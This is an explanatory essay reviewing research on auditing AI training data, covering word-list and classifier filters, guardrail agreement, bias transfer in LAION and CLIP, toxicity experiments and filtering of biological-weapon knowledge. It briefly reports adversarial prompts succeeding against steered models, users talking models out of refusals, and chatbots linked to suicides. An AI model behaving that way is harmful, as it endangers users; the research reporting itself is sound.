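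Auditors have to choose what to analyse. Díaz and colleagues recommend starting with broad questions, such as whether people appear at all, and then prioritising age, gender, and race or ethnicity in connection with sensitive content. This is a sensible way to begin, but it directs auditors towards biases that researchers already know about. All their examples started from a documented bias. A small religious sect that appears in neither the research nor the term list would get no analysis, however badly the dataset portrayed it.

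They reply that the framework can uncover unexpected biases, but that in practice most users will already have aims set by company policy, established tests or a research question. The 2023 version also discusses Sara Hooker's criticism that dataset audits depend on prior decisions about which features to examine. Hooker instead suggests compressing a trained model and looking for the examples on which errors are likely to increase, which can show auditors where to look next. This could reveal a group that nobody had listed, but it requires a trained model.

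### Inferring who people are

Even a well-chosen question may depend on a poor proxy for identity. Díaz and colleagues give the example of Hispanic surnames, which are common in both Latin America and the Philippines. Religion and disability often don't show in a photograph. Díaz and colleagues could not count nonbinary pronouns in C4 because they had no reliable way to separate the singular "they" from the plural. Vocabulary also changes, so a list of disability terms written today would differ from one written 30 years ago.

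For these reasons, they left out a standard list of identities and a fixed method of measuring each one. They want auditors to adapt term lists to the place, update them, and combine several signals. This avoids treating American categories of race as universal, for example, but it makes audits harder to compare. Two auditors could follow the framework and reach different conclusions about the same dataset because they used different lists.

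### No agreed standard for a fair portrayal

An auditor with perfect measurements would still have to decide what the numbers should be. In another example in the 2024 version, C4 had about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. Equal numbers are an obvious target, and Díaz and colleagues suggest duplicating text with the pronouns swapped to reach it. Old age has no obvious target, because a web dataset has no agreed reference population. "Dementia" should probably also be more common near "elderly" than near "young", because dementia is more common in old age.

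Zero can seem like the natural standard for unbiased data because a PMI score of zero means no association. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) says that in an ideal unbiased world, words such as "successful" and "intelligent" would score about zero for every gender, but "female" and "pregnant" would have a high score. PMI can't identify which associations should disappear, so someone has to make that judgement.

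Valentini and colleagues compared the gender associations of occupations in Wikipedia with the share of women in each occupation in the United States and found a correlation of 0.69. Wikipedia's association of nursing with women therefore partly reflects who works as a nurse. As with other associations, whether a model should learn it still depends on how the model will be used.

Díaz and colleagues respond that a good portrayal depends on time and place, and that the size of an acceptable gap can change as society does. They decline to link any particular distribution to a fixed risk, since training large models costs too much for researchers to test every possibility. They make an exception for extreme cases. If the content associated with the label "Asian" is overwhelmingly sexual, they think developers have reason to rebalance or remove it before anyone has shown an effect on a model.

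For less extreme cases, they recommend using the framework to compare successive versions of a dataset and to decide which tests to run on a trained model. For instance, a developer could notice that a new filter had doubled the share of pages about older people that discuss illness. The developer would not first need to decide what the right share is.

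## Auditing the filters instead of the raw data

Comparing a dataset before and after filtering avoids two of the difficulties of auditing raw data. The auditor doesn't have to define harm, because the filter already contains a definition, and can test the filter against its intended purpose. If a pornography filter deletes a page about cervical screening, that is an error regardless of what model is later trained on the data. The auditor also doesn't have to find a reference population, because the unfiltered text serves as one.

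The basic measurement is a removal rate for each group *g*:

*r*(*g*) = removed documents associated with *g* ÷ all documents associated with *g*

If a filter removes a share *r* of the whole dataset and a share *r*(*g*) of the pages that mention a group *g*, the group's share of what remains is its old share multiplied by (1 − *r*(*g*)) ÷ (1 − *r*). The group's share falls whenever its removal rate is higher than the overall rate. A higher removal rate isn't always a mistake, because pages that mention the group may contain more pornography than other pages do, and even a perfect filter would then remove more of them. The auditor therefore also has to read some of what the filter removed.

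### How filters decide

The table explains the eight strategies that Stranisci and Hardmeier identified in their survey, *What Are They Filtering Out?*

| Strategy | How it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Takes text only from trusted collections | BERT (Wikipedia and books) |
| Document seeding | Takes pages that some signal recommends | OpenWebText (links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times) |
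| Quality | Keeps pages that resemble a reference collection | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that scores above a threshold | Dolma |
| Rules | Removes text that contains a listed word or breaks a formatting rule | C4 |
| Address blocklist | Removes whole websites | RefinedWeb |
| Human involvement | People choose the sources or label the text | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Follows the developer's own policy, usually with little detail | Gemini |

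For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of harm filtering at all.

Word lists are the crudest of these methods, but developers still use them. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for phones, describes a word list that removes profanity. A classifier can correct some of a list's mistakes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports two versions of a filter for text relevant to biological weapons. A blocklist alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents from the data for the last phase of training. When a classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist had caught, it cleared almost half of them, and the share removed fell to 4.96 per cent. But outsiders cannot inspect some classifiers. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites Gopher, a DeepMind model whose developers filtered its data with Google's proprietary SafeSearch.

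Quality rules usually remove far more text than harm filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), rules modelled on RefinedWeb's left only 13 per cent of the text. An auditor who examined only the filters labelled "toxicity" would miss most of what developers remove.

### The word list behind C4

C4's "bad words" list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Later audits call it the Shutterstock list, after the photo agency it came from. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this filter and found that it had removed about 8 per cent of the documents, cutting the dataset from 395 million to 365 million. The removed documents held 21 per cent of the tokens and were about three times as long as the rest on average. A rule that rejects a page for a single word removes long pages more often because they have more chances to contain a listed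 word.

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

They then searched for 22 kinds of identity term and found that words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. In a sample of 50 removed documents, they judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the documents in this small sample were the kind of text the list was meant to remove, but the error rate is high for a filter that no one checks page by page.

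In the best-known result, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to label each document's dialect of English. They found that the blocklist had removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. They called this an allocative harm, because models trained on the remaining text may work less well for speakers of the first two dialects. They recommended that developers stop using blocklists.

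Later work casts doubt on the size of this gap. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check its results on C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the 42 per cent partly measures how often the filter removed pages of that kind.

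The list did affect the dialect itself, though. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to detect grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he at home", and found that every feature they tracked became less frequent after filtering.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 gave lower scores to web pages labelled African American English than to pages labelled White English. These labels came from the same unreliable classifier. On text of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than rap lyrics or tweets. The filters may therefore treat everyday speech better than the web results suggest, but the web contains few such transcripts.

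### Seven filters on the same text

To compare filters directly, Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl. Software found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The paper uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table's first row gives the average number of mentions, and the other rows give the percentage that each filter removed.

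| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The Pile's classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
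| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters that reduce harmful content also make vulnerable groups rarer in the data. The table supports this for women under most of the harm filters but hardly at all under Perspective. It gives less support for origin, since the Shutterstock list removed a larger share of Western people than of post-colonial people of the same sex.

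The effect is also small. The Shutterstock list lowers women's share of the mentions from 21.5 per cent to about 21.2 per cent, so nearly all of the imbalance was already in the unfiltered data. The OpenWebText quality filter raises women's share to about 24.7 per cent.

Losses within a group can be more concentrated in particular occupations. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, though that occupation was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may have wanted some of these removals. The experiment also covers only people notable enough for a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat text on private individuals.

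Different filters remove different kinds of harmful text. Words such as "sex" and "porn" accounted for most matches with the Shutterstock list, while the Hatebase list mainly caught terms related to race and misogyny. The Pile's classifier flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's flagged.

Quality filters could not replace the harm filters. The OpenWebText filter kept 69.3 per cent of the sentences the harm filters had flagged but only 55 per cent of all sentences, so the flagged share of the text rose by about a quarter.

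### Quality as a preference for certain people

A filter that favours pages resembling Wikipedia or popular Reddit links also favours certain subjects and the people who write about them. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted each creator's interests, occupation and location from that page. They ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit put 43 per cent of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31 per cent of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth.

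The language filters disadvantaged people who write English in Asia. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian sites were product catalogues, which get low scores in every region. But all four language filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages contained a second language, and others contained names of people and places that the filters misidentified as a second language.

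Some expected biases did not appear. Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that they would favour the polished prose of organisations. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth. They point out that being filtered out can benefit people who never wanted a company to train on their writing.

Image datasets have a similar problem. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the usual filter for CommonPool. The filter keeps the 30 per cent of image-caption pairs that match best according to OpenAI's CLIP model. It excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some groups that were already scarce were excluded the most, a pattern Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". Large quantities of images from sexually explicit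 websites passed both this filter and an earlier one meant to remove them.

Quality filters may explain losses that people blame on toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a collection of queer slang, compares Dolma's scores for each term with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted it. The model's performance correlated with the quality scores but not with the toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that replacing the toxicity filter might not restore the slang.

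### Four filters and three guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published the broadest audit of harm filters so far. It also covers guardrails, which are classifiers that check users' requests to a finished model and the model's replies. The audit used 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. The four filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research.

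Stranisci and colleagues separated 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged from 257,210 sentences, in the same documents, that no filter had. They measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Among the guardrails, which are language models with eight billion parameters, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, at 0.60, but Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. Of the four pretraining filters, Shutterstock's list of rude words came closest to the guardrails, with kappas from 0.25 to 0.50. The other three agreed with them only weakly.

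The next table gives the percentage of sentences flagged, according to whom they mention.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
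| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all seven systems flag marginalised groups too often, but only four do so for transgender people. The Hatebase list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people because it has no anti-transgender slurs, and the other two filters flagged both groups at almost the same rate.

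Stranisci and colleagues based this comparison on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so these are not removal rates for ordinary web text. The Shutterstock list flagged nearly half of the sentences about men in this comparison, but removed only about 2 per cent of mentions of men in the seven-filter experiment.

That choice can make a filter seem to treat groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 2 per cent of all sentences about each group, and Dolma's classifier flags another 2 per cent of those about cisgender people but only another 0.5 per cent of those about transgender people. The Shutterstock list would then account for 50 per cent of the flagged sentences about cisgender people and 80 per cent of those about transgender people, even though it flags sentences about both groups at the same rate.

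The published rates don't quite fit this description of the sample either. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100 per cent, but for cisgender people they add up to 77 per cent. Recalculating the rates on all sentences, flagged or not, would fix both problems.

The Central American figures need similar caution. Rates so close to 100 per cent could come from a few spam sites that repeat one template, and the confidence intervals would not reveal this.

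### Harms the filters missed

The filters also let through text that the guardrails classified as unsafe. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters. Intellectual property and privacy made up 68.6 per cent of Llama-Guard's flags, and none of the filters was designed to detect either. More surprisingly, MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the filters do target.

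These counts show what the filters' definitions of harm leave out, but they don't measure how much harmful text got through. A guardrail raises some false alarms of its own. It is also built to judge conversations, so it may flag a sentence that would be worrying as a request to a chatbot but is harmless on a web page.

### Asking what removal would cost

To compare the systems with human judgement, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman, to read 500 sentences. For each sentence, the students said whether they would remove it, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. In most annotation projects, annotators instead judge whether a text is toxic. The question about removal shows what harm a false alarm could do, and a reader can answer it without knowing what model someone will train.

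The team grouped the students' written reasons into categories. The table shows the main ones, with the number of sentences for each.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Reason to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities (41) | Makes sex workers visible (22) |
| Race | Objectifies people by race (32) | Represents a group (37) |
| Politics | Slanted framing (17) | Expresses a political viewpoint (54) |
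| Risk | Invites risky behaviour (35) | Gives practical information (76) |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination (14) | First-person testimony (16) |

Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, but a student would have kept it because people with warts might need it. Other decisions are harder to reconcile, such as the students' choices to remove an advertisement for webcam performers but keep one for call girls in Hyderabad.

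These two students' answers are the basis for the finding that annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. For the guardrails, the figure was 91.3 per cent. The students gave the same answer on 85 per cent of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46. Together, these figures imply that they would have agreed on 72 per cent by chance, because both usually chose to keep the sentence. If they chose removal equally often, each would have removed about 17 per cent of the 500 sentences, but both would have removed only about 9 per cent. Removing every sentence that either student objected to would remove about 24 per cent. The share kept could therefore range from about 76 to 91 per cent, depending on how one combines their answers.

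The choice of sentences probably raised the figure too. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be more borderline than a random sample of flagged text. Two students from one research group also can't represent the people the sentences describe. These filters probably remove a lot of text that a thoughtful reader would keep, but 88.5 per cent is not a general error rate.

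Judging one sentence at a time also ignores scale. Removing a single sentence about warts does little harm if thousands of similar ones remain. The loss matters when a filter removes much of a dataset's text about a subject or from a group, and detecting that requires measuring removal rates.

### The censorship objection

Some critics worry about filters that work as intended. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for making AI systems safe are equally useful for censorship, because a filter's owner decides what counts as harmful. Filtering before training is the most expensive method to misuse, since it requires training a model from scratch. It is also the most thorough, because a user may be able to talk a model out of a refusal but can't make it repeat facts it never learned.

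Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China, where, according to press reports, companies remove "problematic" text from training data and compile lists of politically sensitive keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers don't want to censor anything. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models withheld information when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had already shaped the Chinese text available for training.

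In the audit of guardrails, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts on sentences that the filters had passed were in the category "politically sensitive". A developer who used Qwen3Guard to clean a pretraining dataset would remove political text along with instructions for crimes.

The examples show that governments use filtering for censorship, but they don't show that safety research made this possible. Keyword lists are old technology, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a model it dislikes. They recognise that societies disagree about where free speech ends, so they use "misuse" only for filtering that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the public's expense.

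They also reject the conclusion that developers should stop building safeguards, citing reports of suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots. Those cases concern finished systems, so they are indirect evidence about pretraining data. More direct evidence comes from C4, where native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study found more inappropriate and stereotyping text in the version not filtered with the word list, although they rarely agreed on which texts were stereotypes. Developers who don't filter are still choosing whose mockery to include in the training data. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers, calls some cleaning "vital" and asks developers to justify their choice of filters and test them for bias. Stranisci and colleagues worry that opponents of hate-speech laws will misuse their findings.

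An auditor can look for censorship the same way they look for bias against a dialect, by comparing removal rates. For example, they could run a filter on pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and on similar pages about killings elsewhere, and see what share of each survives. But this requires access either to the filter or to the data from before and after filtering, and a censor has a strong incentive to refuse both.

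## Testing whether harm in the data reaches the model

Content auditors assume that training on bad content makes a model worse. If they are wrong, removing the content may not help the model and may even harm it. Dodge and colleagues found only a correlation between a skew in C4 and a model's preference between two ethnic groups. Other researchers have since compared skews in data and models across thousands of words, trained models that differ only in their data, and tried to predict a model's behaviour before training it.

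### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Bias transfer is the degree to which a skew measured in the data reappears in a model trained on them. To measure it for an image model, an auditor has to know who appears in the training pictures, which captions often leave out. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in about 376 million of the dataset's images, roughly nine-tenths of the original collection. They worked in four steps:

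1. An object detector, YOLO11, drew a box around each person. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
2. Three vision-language models labelled apparent gender in a sample of 3 million boxes. They also labelled apparent race or ethnicity in 7 million images whose captions contained related words, such as the names of countries.
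3. The team kept examples on which the models agreed and used them to train two smaller classifiers, one for gender and one for race or ethnicity.
4. The two classifiers labelled all the remaining boxes.

One person checked the boxes on 200 images and found 82.5 per cent entirely correct. In 10 per cent, the detector had drawn a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5 per cent it had missed someone. Two people then labelled 648 images for gender and race. Their labels never conflicted with the classifier's on whether someone was a man or a woman, although the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when they chose "unclear". For race or ethnicity, the classifier's agreement with them was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.638, only slightly below their agreement with each other, at 0.654.

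The labels are therefore about as reliable as one person's impression of a stranger. They record how people look to others rather than how they identify, and the gender labels leave out non-binary people. The classifier also marked the race or ethnicity of more than half the people as unclear.

About 42 per cent of the boxes showed men and 35 per cent showed women. White people made up about 28 per cent, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Girrbach and colleagues then took every image whose caption contained one of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of these images with its usual share:

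relative change = share of images with crime words ÷ usual share − 1

The share of men was 57 per cent higher than usual. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was 206 per cent higher, and the share of Black people was 51 per cent higher. The shares of Southeast Asian, Latino and South Asian people were 13 to 20 per cent higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22 per cent lower.

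These figures measure which people appear in pictures whose captions contain crime words, whether or not those people are accused of a crime. Because a caption describes the whole picture, a police officer, a victim or an actor in a crime film counts the same as a suspect. A model trained on the captions might not distinguish them either, but only testing the model would show whether it does.

### Comparing the data with the models

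Girrbach and colleagues ran such a test for gender. They took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and 356 words from a second list that included more adjectives. Each word appeared at least 100 times in the dataset. For a word *c*, they considered the images whose captions contained it and calculated the dataset's bias:

*b*(*c*) = images that show only women ÷ images that show only women or only men

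If "sailor" appeared with 900 pictures of men and 100 of women, *b* would be 0.1.

They measured the bias of CLIP models from the matching scores these models give to pictures and words. Here *F* is a set of pictures of women and *M* a set of pictures of men:

*d*(*c*) = (average score of *c* with *F* − average score of *c* with *M*) ÷ standard deviation of the scores of *c* with all the pictures

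A positive *d* means that the model connects the word more strongly with women. Girrbach and colleagues then looked for the straight line that best predicts the model's bias from the dataset's:

*d*(*c*) ≈ *α* + *β* × *b*(*c*)

The quality of the fit is *R*², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line ÷ sum of squared differences between *d*(*c*) and its average)

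*R*² measures how well the line predicts each word's bias, where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For one CLIP model and the list of roles, *R*² was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with pictures from two other collections. Eleven other CLIP models gave similar results. The fit was weaker for the second list of words, probably because captions often use adjectives to describe things other than people.

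The team prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with "a picture of a" followed by a word such as "sailor" or "client", collected up to 100 suitable pictures for each word, and calculated the share that showed women. *R*² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M, so the comparison assumes that the two datasets have similar skews.

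### What the fit leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. This is strong evidence that an auditor can predict which words a model will associate with men and women by counting pictures of each. Counting is much better than the usual method of comparing a model with employment statistics, which describe the world and not the training data.

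*R*² measures how well differences between words in the dataset predict differences between words in the model, so this result doesn't mean that the data caused 60 to 70 per cent of the bias and the training method caused the rest. If a model leaned towards men by the same extra amount for every word, *α* would change but *R*² would not. *R*² would also stay the same if a model doubled every skew in its data, although *β* would double. A model can therefore have a high *R*² whether it exaggerates or reduces the dataset's bias.

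The fit also doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the data. "Sailor" may lean towards men partly because it appears near "captain" and "navy", which have their own skews. A developer who balanced only the pictures captioned "sailor" might leave much of the association in place. Girrbach and colleagues mention such indirect effects as one possible source of the unexplained 30 to 40 per cent. Replacing the straight line with a curve raised *R*² by only one to three percentage points.

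The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with pictures of people who weren't White. This is a serious gap, since the largest skew in the crime words concerned Middle Eastern people. The dataset's shortage of pictures of some groups therefore made it harder to measure how models treat them.

Birhane and colleagues' portrait test provides a little evidence. Their two small models trained on LAION-400M labelled Black men "criminal" most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian men. This order roughly matches the crime-word counts, but with only four groups the match could be a coincidence. The rates also differed so much between model designs that an auditor with only the counts could perhaps have guessed which group would be labelled "criminal" most often, but not the rate.

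### Filtering toxic text and retraining

Retraining a model on altered data is a more direct test. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale for the time, training 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document in C4 and The Pile with the Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They used a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the "bad words" list.

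They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, how well it detected toxic text after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) for that task, and how well it answered questions on other subjects. The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
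| Inverse | 92.2 | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9 | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8 | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8 | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8 | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The auditor's assumption holds for the first test. The more toxic text Longpre and colleagues removed, the less toxic text the model produced. The "bad words" list reduced toxic output by 25.6 per cent but removed 21 per cent of the text. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, reduced toxic output by almost as much and removed 14 per cent.

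Part of the measured reduction may be an artifact of using Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the model's output. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless way of speaking as toxic, removing that speech from the data would register as an improvement in the model.

The loss in detection is less certain. Longpre and colleagues give two scores for unfiltered C4 on one detection test, 91.2 and 93.1, in different comparisons. If the same data can produce scores that far apart, most of the small changes in the detection column could be due to chance. Under the strictest filter, the score on the most difficult test fell from 84.2 to 75.6, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

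Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have answered questions less well simply because they had less text to learn from. But a filter for low-quality text that kept only 46 per cent of C4 slightly improved the average question-answering score, so removing text doesn't always lower scores.

That quality filter also raised toxic output by 9.6 per cent. Books are one likely reason for such results, because the classifier rated them highly even though they contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from The Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2 per cent and question-answering performance by 2.7 per cent. A developer who audits only the toxicity filter could therefore miss that a quality filter partly offsets its effect.

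### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most people use a language model only after its developer has trained it further to be polite and helpful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic pretraining data still does harm after this further training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so adding 4chan text increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

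They expected toxic text to help because of how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and changing one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues call the largest overlap a concept's entanglement:

*E*(*i*) = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other concept *j*

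Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are directions of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction overlaps with no other.

They first tested the idea in a toy model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, where at least one pair must overlap by at least √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or 0.43. When they made some patterns rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the rest. The difference shrank as they added examples. By analogy, if toxicity is rare in the data, a model may store it mixed up with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it may damage those concepts.

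Results from the larger models gave some support to this explanation. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from each model's internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate on average for the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than for the one trained with none, and more of them were highly accurate.

The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They gave the models a written instruction to be respectful, fine-tuned them on examples of good answers, or used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts.

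| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 and 31.2 | 49.5 and 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 and 31.0 | 29.1 and 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 and 28.0 | 37.6 and 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 and 29.7 | 27.5 and 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 and 24.8 | 16.3 and 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 and 13.3 | 2.6 and 7.1 |

Without treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, as a content audit would predict. After every treatment, it was less toxic. The difference was small for fine-tuning on examples but large for DPO and weak steering. With steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10 per cent of the training text came from 4chan, and declined beyond that.

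Strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting text. Its uncertainty about the next token rose from the equivalent of choosing among 14 equally likely tokens to about 25. Weak steering barely changed this figure.

Li and colleagues also tested whether adversarial prompts could make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, 92 of 200 prompts (46 per cent) succeeded against the C4 model and 77 of 200 (38.5 per cent) against the 4chan model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

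The experiment is good evidence that an audit of pretraining data can get even the direction of an effect wrong if it ignores later training. It is weaker evidence that developers should add abusive text to their data. The models were small and were trained on little text by current standards. C4 also contained some toxic text already, as Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1 per cent of its pages toxic. The experiment did not include a comparison with the same amount of harmless forum text, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from toxicity and how much from extra conversation. Li and colleagues say that 25 per cent is too much and that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

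### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better at keeping particular knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and removed documents related to biological weapons from the data for only some of them. The stricter filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. To keep the number of tokens equal, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so a shorter training run can't explain the results.

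The researchers could not safely test for the ability to build a weapon, so they used questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test was right 46 per cent of the time, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options.

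The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge outside biology. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, because a fast word search cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents and only the rest needed a classifier.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed medical documents from the training data. For others, they kept the documents but hid the individual medical words and phrases.

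They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, removing whole documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and hiding the medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. This means an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

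On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in science and other subjects hardly changed. When asked about health, they still used medical words, but rarely correctly. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Hiding tokens also did less damage to related knowledge than removing whole documents, because a document about farming that mentions a disease could remain in the data.

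A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from abstracts of biology papers. It tested its models with and without the abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well when they had it. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web, although a person who can find the information may not need the model.

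### Why toxicity and knowledge behave differently

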